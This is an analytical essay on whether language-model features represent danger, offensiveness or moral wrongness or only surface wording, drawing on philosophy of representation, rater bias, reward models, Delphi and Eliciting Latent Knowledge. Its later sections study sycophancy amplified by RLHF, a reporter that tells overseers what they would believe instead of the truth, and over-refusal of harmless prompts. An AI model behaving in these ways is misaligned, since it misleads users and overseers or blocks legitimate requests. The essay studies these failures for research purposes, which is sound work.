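Some responses are weaker evidence than others of what a feature represents. A chatbot may have to refuse a request because it is harmful, illegal, or against a company rule, so a feature that only produces refusals could represent any of these. Similarly, withdrawing is an appropriate response to both disgusting and dangerous things.

A feature with several uses can describe something more definite, even if it is less directive. Suppose the same feature helps a chatbot refuse a request, answer correctly that the request could cause harm, and explain what the harm would be. A company rule might explain why the refusals succeeded, but not why the descriptions of the harm were correct. Harmfulness would explain all three. This argument depends on one feature serving all these uses, and the experiments by Orgad and colleagues don't establish whether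 one does or whether each ability has its own feature.

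## When attributing value explains more than attributing a cue

If harmfulness explains what a feature does and a company rule doesn't, that is a reason to say that the feature represents harmfulness. Schroeter and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general demand. Anyone who claims that a state represents value has to show that the claim explains something that a cheaper description leaves out. They address philosophers of emotion, who would have to defend three claims about a state such as fear:

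1. Fear contains a vehicle, an internal structure that stands for danger and combines with a representation of the thing feared.
2. The vehicle has correctness conditions of its own, which don't come from an outside interpreter or from the person's other concepts.
3. Those correctness conditions concern danger, and not some descriptive property that usually accompanies it.

Anyone who says that a feature represents danger needs the same three claims. Any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a feature could have correctness conditions that concern only alarming words, not danger.

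### Magnetic bacteria, a watch and a desert ant

Some bacteria need water with very little oxygen. Their magnetosomes, which are tiny magnetic structures, line up with the earth's magnetic field and point the bacteria downwards, where there is less oxygen. The alignment varies reliably with magnetic north, depth, low oxygen and safety. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, the alignment represents the direction away from oxygen under Millikan's theory.

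Schroeter and colleagues see no reason to think that the magnetic bacterium represents anything. We can explain its movements by describing why magnetosomes respond to magnetic fields, how a field turns them, how they turn the bacterium, and how its flagella push it forward. As with the bacteria that respond to light, mentioning content adds nothing to the explanation. They think one sign of this is that scientists don't seriously argue over whether the content is "north", "no oxygen" or "safe".

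But a complete mechanical explanation doesn't rule out representation. The tokens and weights explain every activation of a danger feature, and neurons presumably do the same for human fear. Rupert illustrates the worry that content plays no causal role with an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass, where the meaning of the words may have nothing to do with the breakage. Dretske can reply, as with the milking stool, that content explains why a state came to trigger a behaviour, even if the content doesn't trigger the behaviour itself.

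Schroeter and colleagues ask for the most economical explanation as well as a complete one, and their challenge seems better read as a demand for economy. Four mechanical steps cover every case for the bacterium, but the mechanical explanation of a large network takes billions of multiplications and covers only a single message. Saying that the feature is high when the text describes a danger would be far more economical, if it is true.

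Grzankowski's *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?* compares a watch gear with a desert ant, which helps show what a vehicle has to do. The gear varies with the position of the minute hand, as its maker intended, and it can slip, but it doesn't seem to represent where the hand is. The ant keeps a running total of its distance and direction from its nest. If an experimenter moves the ant, it walks to where the nest would be if it hadn't been moved, then searches in widening loops. It stops when it finds the nest, but not when it finds a pebble or a leaf. The nest can't explain why the search begins, because it isn't there. The ant seems to have a stand-in for the nest that it can use in the nest's absence.

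A chatbot might use a stand-in for danger in a similar way. Suppose a user reports an overdose, changes the subject, and ten messages later asks "Should I go to bed now?" The answer depends on the danger from the overdose, which the user no longer mentions. The network could reuse what it computed at the earlier message, or it could work out the danger again, since that message is still in the text. Researchers could test this by lowering the danger feature at the earlier message only. If the answer changes, the network is probably reusing something it computed there. Alternatively, on the view that Deonna and Teroni defend, danger may be only a way of representing the dose. The feature might then make the chatbot dwell on the dose and answer urgently without providing a stand-in for danger that other computations could use.

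### Sweetness and nutrients

Even when a state clearly represents something, it can be unclear which property it represents. Schroeter and colleagues consider a five-year-old who chooses ice cream over broccoli. It makes sense to say that she has found ice cream sweet and likes sweet things, but it is odd to say that she has perceived its concentrated nutrients and likes those. Our ancestors probably evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were nutritious, which explains why people have the taste but not why she chose the ice cream. If she were after nutrients, we would expect her to reject artificially sweetened food, or at least to have some ability to tell which foods are nutritious.

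The prompts in which danger and alarming wording don't match do the same job as the sweetener:

| | Cue and value | Cue without value | Value without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child | a ripe mango | a dessert made with sweetener | plain lentils |
| The danger feature | a house fire described as "deadly" | the hot sauce message | the barbecue in the tent |

If a child eats the sweetened dessert but refuses the lentils, a liking for sweetness explains both choices. Similarly, if a feature activates strongly on the harmless but alarmingly worded hot sauce example and weakly on the dangerous but calmly worded barbecue example, "alarming wording" explains all of its behavior. Calling it a "danger" feature would lead us to expect abilities it lacks.

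Schroeter and colleagues use this point against Prinz's and Price's accounts of fear, because danger seems too abstract for a simple emotional system to represent. But they don't deny that people's judgements are about danger. A language model can combine facts about charcoal, tents and ventilation, so it may be closer to a person making a judgement than to a frog snapping at pellets. The ice-cream case is therefore a useful test for a danger feature, but it gives little reason to expect the feature to fail.

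### Constancy in sight and smell

Schroeter and colleagues borrow from Burge a way to tell when a sensory state has correctness conditions of its own. In *Origins of perception*, Burge gives a central role to constancies, such as seeing a tilted plate as round. The retinal image doesn't determine what is in front of us, because an oval plate seen straight on can produce the same image.

Size shows the calculation involved. A plate 25 cm across fills an angle of about 0.25 radians (14 degrees) from one metre away and 0.125 radians from two metres. For small angles,

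size ≈ angle × distance

so both views give 25 cm. The angle halves, but the visual system can recover the same size if it has information about distance. Its result can also be wrong. If it misjudges the distance, it gets the wrong size, even though it registered the light correctly. This gap between what the eye registers and what vision makes of it is why Burge thinks that vision needs correctness conditions.

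Burge thinks smell is different. A nose registers the chemicals in the air that reaches it, and an animal can find food by moving to wherever the smell is stronger. We can explain this without supposing that the animal represents how smelly the food itself is. Burge suggests that even when we recognise the smell of a banana, the objective property comes from a concept we associate with the smell, not from the sense of smell itself.

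Constancy probably isn't enough for representation. A camera that corrects for yellow lamplight keeps white paper white in its pictures, but few people would say the camera perceives anything. Still, constancy is good evidence against the simpler description, that the feature tracks a surface cue, because the cue can't explain the output if the output stays the same while the cue changes.

### Constancy in a danger feature

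For a 70 kg adult, 1,000 mg of Tylenol is an ordinary dose of about 14 mg per kilogram, but for a 5 kg baby it is a dangerous 200 mg per kilogram. A feature that represents danger would have to combine the number of milligrams with body weight, much as vision combines angle with distance in the plate example. A feature that only registers large numbers would be equally active for the adult and the baby.

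If the feature represents danger, it should also be high when the usual signs of danger are missing. A text can state a danger calmly ("We've brought the barbecue into the tent for the night"), state it in French, or only imply it ("The ice creaked as the children skated towards the middle"). The feature should be low when alarming words describe something safe, as in "The comedian killed last night, we were all dying". Translation is the weakest of these checks, because a network could have one feature for alarming words in every language.

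Here are two hypothetical features, with their average activations on four kinds of message:

| Message | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| dangerous, alarming words | 9 | 9 |
| dangerous, calm words | 7 | 3 |
| safe, alarming words | 3 | 7 |
| safe, calm words | 1 | 1 |

On the top and bottom rows alone, A and B are identical. To find the effect of danger on A, we subtract its average on safe messages from its average on dangerous ones:

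(9 + 7)/2 − (3 + 1)/2 = 6

The effect of wording on A is

(9 + 3)/2 − (7 + 1)/2 = 2

Like human vision, A isn't perfectly constant, but danger affects it three times as much as wording does. For B, wording has the larger effect.

A danger feature can also stay low on a calm message because the network lacks the relevant information. If the network never learned that burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, the feature may stay low for the barbecue message and still represent danger, just as a camper can fear danger without knowing about this one. Researchers can check by asking the chatbot about the risk. If it explains the risk correctly while the feature stays low, missing information isn't the reason.

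### Sounding dangerous and being dangerous

Schroeter and colleagues doubt that anything in an emotional system requires us to distinguish how things appear to the system from how they are. Being startled, for example, directs our attention to something outside us but doesn't require a model of how dangerous that thing is.

A network would have this kind of distinction if it had one feature for "sounds dangerous" and another for "is dangerous", and used them differently. The chatbot should answer yes when asked whether the hot sauce message sounds alarming, and no when asked whether anyone is in danger. Steering along each feature should mainly change the corresponding answer.

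We could also track both features through a sentence such as "This stuff is deadly, I put it on all my tacos". Most language models process text from left to right, so at "deadly" the network has no information about tacos, and both features might be high. By the end, the danger feature should have fallen while the other still registers the wording. That would resemble someone mistaking a rope for a snake and then looking again. It would also partly meet Wu's condition that an error be a failure within the system's own organisation, because the network itself would have corrected the first reading.

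This only separates the wording from the situation the text describes. If a user took 800 mg but typed 8,000, the described situation is itself misleading. To allow for that, the network would have to represent what the user reported separately from what the user did. A reply such as "Did you mean 800?" would be some evidence that it does.

### Content as a gloss

All of this assumes there is a fact about what a feature represents. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan denies that a state needs any special relation to the thing it represents. On Egan's view, we attribute content because it is useful, as an informal "gloss" on processes we can fully describe without it.

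One of her examples is an early stage of vision that takes the light intensity at each point of an image and computes how fast it changes from point to point. Theorists say the result represents an edge, which lets them call it accurate when an edge caused it and mistaken when something else did. But the calculation, together with the fact that such changes normally come from edges, already explains why the process works.

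Egan applies the same view to the frog. We may say that its signal means "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the mechanism catches prey. On this view, an engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gave a false alarm about hot sauce can say that the feature represents alarming wording, and a hospital that wants to know why the chatbot is useful can say, just as correctly, that the same feature represents danger. This would explain why philosophers can agree about everything the frog does and still disagree about what its signal means.

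A reader of Egan's summary objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it, so the gloss can't be a separate layer. Egan replied that theorists do describe what they want to explain in such terms, but their explanation needn't use them. Other critics give content a larger role. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is part of the explanation in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. Ramsey's *Defending Representation Realism* (2021) argues that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or amount to realism or to denying that representations exist.

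In practice, Egan's view leaves less to the theorist than it may seem. We choose what to ask about a feature according to our purposes, but those purposes don't affect whether it will be high on the barbecue message. Egan can accept this, because the theory proper includes correlations between the feature and the world. She holds that whether a mismatch counts as an error depends on our purposes.

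### Content as a useful pattern

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes realists as thinking that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter of what is inside them, like whether they have a virus, while interpretationists think it is more like whether someone has style. Dennett takes a position between the two. He thinks beliefs belong to a real pattern in behaviour, which we can use to predict what someone will do, but that in some cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes.

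We can measure how useful a pattern is by how many bits it saves when we describe a feature. If a feature is high on half of 1,000 messages, listing its state for each message takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "high when there is danger" is right for 98% of the messages, recording its errors takes about 141 bits. If "high when the words are alarming" is right for 90%, recording its errors takes about 469. We also have to count the bits needed to state each rule, which depend on our vocabulary. "Danger" is one word to us, but someone without the concept might need pages to explain it. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on who is describing the feature, even though the 328-bit difference in recording errors does not.

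Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, objects that such a pattern doesn't explain anything. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, we can infer that Johnny, one of those boys, was born on a weekday, but we haven't explained why. She also asks why we should expect the pattern to continue. If some ink marks on a sheet of paper look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we can expect the rest of the sheet to look like Stockholm only if we think someone drew a map. Likewise, a feature's success on 200 test messages is a better guide to how it will do on the next message if we know that training shaped the feature to respond to danger.

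### Millikan's case for more abstract contents

Millikan would also reject the lesson of the ice-cream case. Reading the frog's signal as "black speck" may let us predict when the frog will snap, but on her theory only food explains why snapping has kept frogs alive.

*Teleosemantics* reports that vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. "Large spotted shape" might predict when a monkey gives the leopard alarm, but it wouldn't explain why climbing a tree is a good response, which depends on there being a leopard. Similarly, alarming wording may predict when a chatbot urges someone to get help, but danger explains why the advice helps.

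Millikan admits that it is vague how abstract such contents are, so there may be no principled answer to whether the frog's signal is about a fly, nutrition or a certain protein. But this vagueness doesn't make "black speck" acceptable again. She also allows that a state can be equivocal if selection favours its carrying two kinds of information that don't quite coincide. A feature that a chatbot uses both to judge danger and to match the user's tone might be equivocal between danger and wording.

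Schroeter and colleagues would answer that this explains the history of a response and its success, but not what the individual will do next. They would be right, but both are worth explaining, and neither side can show that the term "content" belongs to only one of these explanations. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes an empirical test instead of relying on intuition about such cases. When researchers want to predict a feature's errors, what it will do next matters more.

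### A criterion and a case it leaves open

Jonathan Bennett suggests in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that concepts such as belief earn their place only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. A calm note about a barbecue, a French report of an overdose and a story about creaking ice have few words in common, so a value that unified a feature's responses to them would be doing some work. This suggests a criterion:

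*A feature represents an evaluative property, and not a cue, if attributing that property predicts the feature's activity and effects in new cases where the two come apart, and no equally simple description in terms of cues predicts them as well.*

Millikan would disagree, but by this criterion a feature that responds only to alarming words represents those words, even if training preserved it because it helped people in danger.

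The criterion works only if we can tell which cases have the property without looking at the feature. We can for Tylenol, because doctors can measure what a dose does to the liver. But a feature for offensiveness might have a low activation on a joke about old women drivers, which most people find harmless and a few find demeaning. If the joke is harmless, "offensive" correctly predicts the low activation, but if it is demeaning, "would offend most people" predicts it better. We have to decide whether the joke is offensive before we can tell which description predicts better, and we can't settle that by testing the network further.

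## Features trained on human ratings

Developers who want a network to detect offensive comments usually pay raters to flag them, then train the network to predict the flags. The training signal is therefore the raters' verdict, which training treats as correct even when raters miss an insult or flag a friendly greeting.

### What the network converges on

Suppose a proportion p of raters would flag a comment, and the network gives a flag the probability q. Over many ratings, the average log loss, which is the usual loss for this task, is

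loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this loss as q changes is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the probability that a rater will flag the text. If 70% of raters would flag a comment, the loss is 0.61 for an answer of 0.7 and 0.76 for an answer of 0.9, even if the comment really is offensive. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a network trained on moral judgements at best reproduces what a poll of its raters would have found at the time.

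Now suppose people write comments in two dialects, and 10% of the comments in each are offensive. Raters flag all of these. They also wrongly flag 10% of the inoffensive comments in the first dialect, which they don't know well. For 1,000 comments in each dialect, the flags are

first dialect: 100 + 10% of 900 = 190, or 19%

second dialect: 100 + 0 = 100, or 10%

The network's average probability of a flag settles at 19% for the first dialect and 10% for the second. Chance typically moves the 19% by about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 rated comments and by about 0.04 with a million, so more ratings only bring the network closer to the wrong figure.

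The harm this does depends on which comments the raters get wrong. If their mistakes are random, every inoffensive comment in the first dialect gets a probability of 0.1, and a moderator who removes only comments above 0.5 removes none of them. But if raters always misread the same 90 comments, perhaps because they contain a greeting that sounds rude to outsiders, the network can learn to give each of those comments a probability near 1.

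Extra raters help only with random mistakes. If three raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of the inoffensive comments, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8% of them. If all three make those mistakes because they misread the greeting, the majority verdict is still wrong on 10%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and that checking whether they agree won't remove it.

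### Whether all the raters could be wrong

The example assumes that 10% of the comments are offensive whatever the raters think. Whether that makes sense depends on what offensiveness is.

On a dispositional analysis, a remark is offensive if it tends to offend normal people under suitable conditions. Some philosophers treat colours this way, holding that to be red is to look red to normal observers in good light. On a merit-based analysis, a remark is offensive if it merits anger, whether or not anyone gets angry. In *Emotions as Value Enablers*, Teroni credits John McDowell with emphasising this difference between the responses a thing tends to cause and the responses it merits.

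The dispositional analysis requires us to say who counts as normal. If normal people are those who understand the dialect, the greeting is inoffensive, and the raters are wrong because they aren't among those people. Ratings from the right people, under the right conditions, would partly constitute offensiveness, so those people couldn't all be wrong together. But if "normal people" means the general public, and the public resents the greeting, then the greeting is offensive. The network's 19% would be correct, and our assumption that only 10% of the comments were offensive would be false.

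On the merit-based analysis, the greeting insults nobody, so anger at it is misplaced, and the correct figure is 10% even if every rater in the country flags it. Ratings are then evidence of offensiveness, and all the raters can make the same mistake.

One argument for the merit-based analysis comes from how we defend such judgements. Teroni observes that if someone doubts that a joke is funny, you have to point to something about the joke, such as its timing, because it doesn't help to reply that it amused you. A dispositionalist can answer that one person's amusement is weak evidence of what normal people find funny, and that a large survey would be a better reply. But a survey still doesn't seem to answer a doubter who thinks that everyone is laughing at something that isn't funny.

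Prejudice is a harder problem for the dispositional analysis. Talat and colleagues note that in some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views. If normal people there take no offence at a slur against Roma people, the analysis seems to imply that the slur isn't offensive there. A defender can count people as normal only if they are well informed and free of prejudice. But deciding which attitudes are prejudices seems to involve deciding which responses are merited, which leaves little difference between the two analyses.

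The merit-based analysis has a practical problem because it provides no way to measure merit. If a developer hires an expert to decide which comments merit anger, the expert is just another rater. The problem doesn't arise for dangerous doses, because doctors can measure their effects.

### Dialect and the attitudes of raters

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports something like the two-dialect example in real data. Crowdworkers had labelled two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely the tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

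Sap and colleagues then trained networks on the labels with log loss and ran them on other tweets. The network trained on the smaller collection gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. The ratio is close to that of 19% to 10%. But Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, whereas we could stipulate this in the two-dialect example. They say that checking the assumption would require a deep understanding of social norms.

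Among tweets that the raters had not labelled offensive, the network also classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. When a network can't distinguish two tweets, it gives both the average of their labels. More than three-quarters of the tweets in this collection were labelled offensive, so this averaging may have led the network to predict "offensive" for tweets in the dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) adds that networks may learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels, so better raters might not fully solve the problem.

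Ratings of the same text can change when raters are prompted to consider its dialect or its author's race. Sap and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, with different workers in each. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

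This shows that the labels partly reflect what raters know about the author. The lower figures aren't necessarily the correct ones, since some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The wording of the question also mattered. In the first group, only 26.9% of answers said the tweet was offensive to the rater personally. A network trained on answers to one question would therefore learn a different property from a network trained on answers to the other, although developers might call both "offensiveness".

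In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and others examined how raters' beliefs related to their ratings. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Raters with more traditional values were somewhat more likely to find vulgar posts offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. Contrary to expectation, the raters' race made no difference to how they rated posts in African American English. Choosing raters by race alone might therefore not have corrected the labels.

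### When raters disagree

Human ratings give a feature a clear target only if the raters mostly agree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement on several sets of ratings using α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for politeness, at 0.44, and lower for toxicity (0.27) and the safety of conversations (0.24). The safety set had 123 ratings for each item, but collecting more ratings only gives a better estimate of how people divide and doesn't reduce their disagreement.

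Developers often reduce such ratings to a majority vote. Suppose that 30% of raters belong to the group that a comment is about, that all of them flag it, and that nobody else does. A network trained on the individual ratings will give the comment a probability of 0.3, while one trained on the majority vote will give it a probability near zero. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes this problem in toxicity data, where the outvoted raters may be the people the comments harm most.

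*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. No single correction would therefore make outsiders' ratings match members' ratings.

Under the dispositional analysis, a developer could treat a group's members as the "normal people" for judging remarks about that group. That choice seems reasonable, but its best justification is probably that members understand such remarks better. If so, their ratings respond to something in the remark itself, which is closer to the merit-based analysis. Members also disagree among themselves, so the network will still learn whatever probability results from the split in their ratings.

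### Reward models and flattery

Developers also use ratings to train the reward models that score a chatbot's answers. A feature in a reward model that seems to represent a good answer might represent only what pleases raters. The dialect problem can recur in these models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and matching texts in what they call White Mainstream English. The models agreed less well with human preferences on the African American Language texts, with accuracy 4% lower on average, and frequently scored those texts below the matching ones.

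A second worry is flattery, or sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias in favour of agreement can grow. They use a standard idealisation of training, in which the probability of each answer y becomes proportional to

old probability of y × e^(β × reward of y)

where β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user claims that 8,000 mg of Tylenol is a normal daily dose. To keep the example simple, let every answer that agrees earn 0.5 more than every answer that corrects the user. Then

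new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.5β)

If the chatbot agreed with the claim 20% of the time before this training, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. After training, it agrees 29% of the time with β at 1 and 65% of the time with β at 4. The reward model is equally biased in both cases, but a higher β increases the effect of that bias on the chatbot. If the chatbot never agreed before training, its odds stay at zero, which is why Shapira and colleagues say that optimisation amplifies such biases without creating them.

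Rewards vary among real answers, which can make the outcome harder to predict. Even if corrections receive higher rewards on average, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can dominate when β is large. Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward were common and changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three sets of human preferences, the preferred answers validated the user slightly more on average. But ties were common, the size of the effect differed between the sets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore don't uniformly reward flattery, although some do on some topics.

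*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with people and found that the models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but that their preferences on jargon and vague statements differed greatly from people's. The models seem to have learned the preference for agreement fairly accurately from raters, whereas their preference for jargon looks more like a failure to learn what raters prefer. Predicting human preferences better could therefore correct the preference for jargon, but not the preference for agreement.

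*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user had suggested an answer. When that answer was wrong, every model favoured agreeing with it more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. The researchers then tried to reduce this bias by intervening on the models' activations, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss. They concluded that agreement with the user lies along the same directions as useful information.

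We might expect this if users are usually right, since a user's opinion is then good evidence about the answer. A reward model could use one feature for both "the user agrees" and "this is correct". The failed intervention means we can't assume that a feature represents the quality of answers just because it predicts good ones. The model may still have a separate feature for correctness, which a better method might find.

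### Delphi, a network trained on moral judgements

The most direct attempt to train a network on people's evaluations is Delphi, first released in 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi learned from 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Most of the judges were educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi labels "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong.

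Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time on situations outside its training data, while older general-purpose language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched them between 60.2% and 79.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that Delphi learned to predict those people's verdicts. Whether it learned anything about right and wrong depends on how good their verdicts were, which the score doesn't measure.

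Jiang and colleagues also used a standard independent of the raters. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, giving about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone should have every right and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about people's wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, overall disagreement fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been accurate reports that poor people often lack such rights in practice.

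Other errors reflected who the raters were. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early response to Delphi, objected that Delphi's developers had claimed their raters were diverse without giving evidence. But some errors probably didn't come from the raters. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children as wasteful but spending $15 million as okay. Few raters would have agreed, so Delphi seems to have failed here even to reproduce its raters' opinions.

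Talat and colleagues reject averaging moral judgements. They compare it with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close. Anyone can check the weight of an ox, whereas they regard morality as something people work out through debate. They also point out that past majorities accepted slavery, so an average taken at the time would have approved of it.

Even for the ox, the average was accurate only because the errors roughly cancelled out. If everyone had mistaken a bull for a cow and guessed 100 kg too low, the average would have been 100 kg too low. Shared moral prejudice could skew an average in the same way, so one can accept this part of the objection and still think that moral questions have correct answers.

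Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi's outputs describe what particular people judge, and that the researchers don't necessarily endorse those judgements. Talat and colleagues answer that telling a user "it's wrong" is also prescribing, whatever the developers intended. Both points seem right. Delphi is trained to predict people's verdicts, but its output omits the qualification that this is what most of its raters would say. Labelling a feature inside Delphi "wrong" omits the same qualification.

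Delphi also mixed several kinds of judgment. Talat and colleagues note that it called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a judgment about health rather than ethics. A feature for "bad" could therefore represent something as broad as "people advise against this" and still match the labels closely.

### Saying what is so and saying what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, put the difference between truth and verdict at the centre of a research problem. 

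"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine although the diamond is gone. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor needs information about the tampering. The goal is to train a second part, the reporter, to use that information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

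People watch the video and see the actions, then supply the training answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions.

If people label every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. This is the disjunction problem again, with a human belief in place of the alarming wording. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it copies those mistakes.

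A danger feature could work in either way:

| Message | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| "I just took 500 mg of tylenol" | safe | safe |
| "I just took 8,000 mg of tylenol" | dangerous | dangerous |
| "I have taken 500 mg of tylenol every hour since yesterday" | dangerous | safe, if raters don't do the sum |

Only the third message separates the human simulator from the direct translator, because we can predict the raters' mistake. If raters mislabel a random 2% of messages, nothing in a message shows whether its label is wrong, so the human simulator can do no better than a direct translator that allows for a 2% error rate. But if the mislabeled 2% are all messages about repeated small doses, the human simulator can predict every label and reach a loss near zero, while the direct translator can't get below about 0.14 bits per label.

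To test for the difference, researchers therefore need cases in which they know the truth without relying on raters and also know how raters will go wrong. A toxicologist can provide such cases for Tylenol. The network must also be able to add up the doses, or both reporters will call the third message safe.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to find a training method that would produce the direct translator even where people can't check the answers. A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the video, so its answers would vary a lot without being any more truthful.

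Other researchers have used probes to look for the information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) assumes that a network has the relevant knowledge but that we can't trust its output, and searches for patterns in the activations that indicate the truth even when the output is false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a control that is helpful for this sort of work. It examines agreement with a user's false claim only where the network answers a neutral question correctly, which rules out ignorance as the reason for the agreement.

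The two reporters may not always differ on offensiveness. On the dispositional analysis, a reporter that correctly simulates the right people under the right conditions also reports what is offensive, so a direct translator would have nothing to add. The simulating reporter can still go wrong by simulating the wrong people, such as raters who don't know the dialect. On the merit-based analysis, the reporters differ whenever people are offended by something that doesn't merit offense, but we would have to agree on which cases those are before we could build a test.

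## Tests on features that detect harmful requests

Much of the experimental work on evaluative features concerns harmful requests, because developers want chatbots to refuse them. A probe for harm could flag these requests before the chatbot starts to reply, using little compute. But harmful requests tend to share a vocabulary, so a probe can score well without detecting harm. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" (that is, stop a running program) and "How can I kill a person?" both contain the word "kill", but only the second asks for help with something harmful.

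### Familiar prompts and a classifier that sees only words

The easiest test uses new prompts from the same collections as the training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on chatbots' activations at the last token of each prompt. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of ordinary prompts. The probes classified more than 98% of held-out prompts correctly, so they hadn't merely memorised their training examples. But the two collections were written by different people for different purposes, so the probes could have relied on vocabulary or phrasing.

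To test how well the words alone identify malicious prompts, researchers train a second classifier that uses only the text. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. Suppose malicious and ordinary prompts are equally common. If "steal" is 20 times as common in malicious prompts as in ordinary ones, and "recipe" is five times as common in ordinary ones, a prompt containing both has odds of 20/5, or 4 to 1, of being malicious. This method was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

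Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes also rely on surface patterns, but by itself it shows only that they could have. Testing whether they do requires prompts whose wording doesn't match their harmfulness, as with the danger reader and the wording reader.

### Removing the harm but keeping the phrasing

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar the same. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the cleaned prompts without changing their content, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased versions correctly.

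The phrasing of a request therefore strongly affected the probes. Individual words did too, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts like the one about the Python process.

The cleaning may have exaggerated the effect of phrasing. GPT-4o was told to substitute harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as an example replacement for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may have been close to nonsense, and we can infer little from how a probe classifies nonsense. Rephrasing these prompts may also have turned them back into ordinary English.

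### Alarming words in both harmful and harmless prompts

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. It has 250 of these requests, called hard negatives, in ten types that include words with two meanings, figures of speech, definitions and historical events. The other 200 prompts are unsafe requests that use the same alarming words, so "kill" appears in both groups and doesn't show whether a prompt is safe.

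In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest using four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as chatbots. Each test held out a whole type of safe prompt together with its unsafe contrasts, so if the Python question was in the test, the probe had not been trained on any other prompts of its type.

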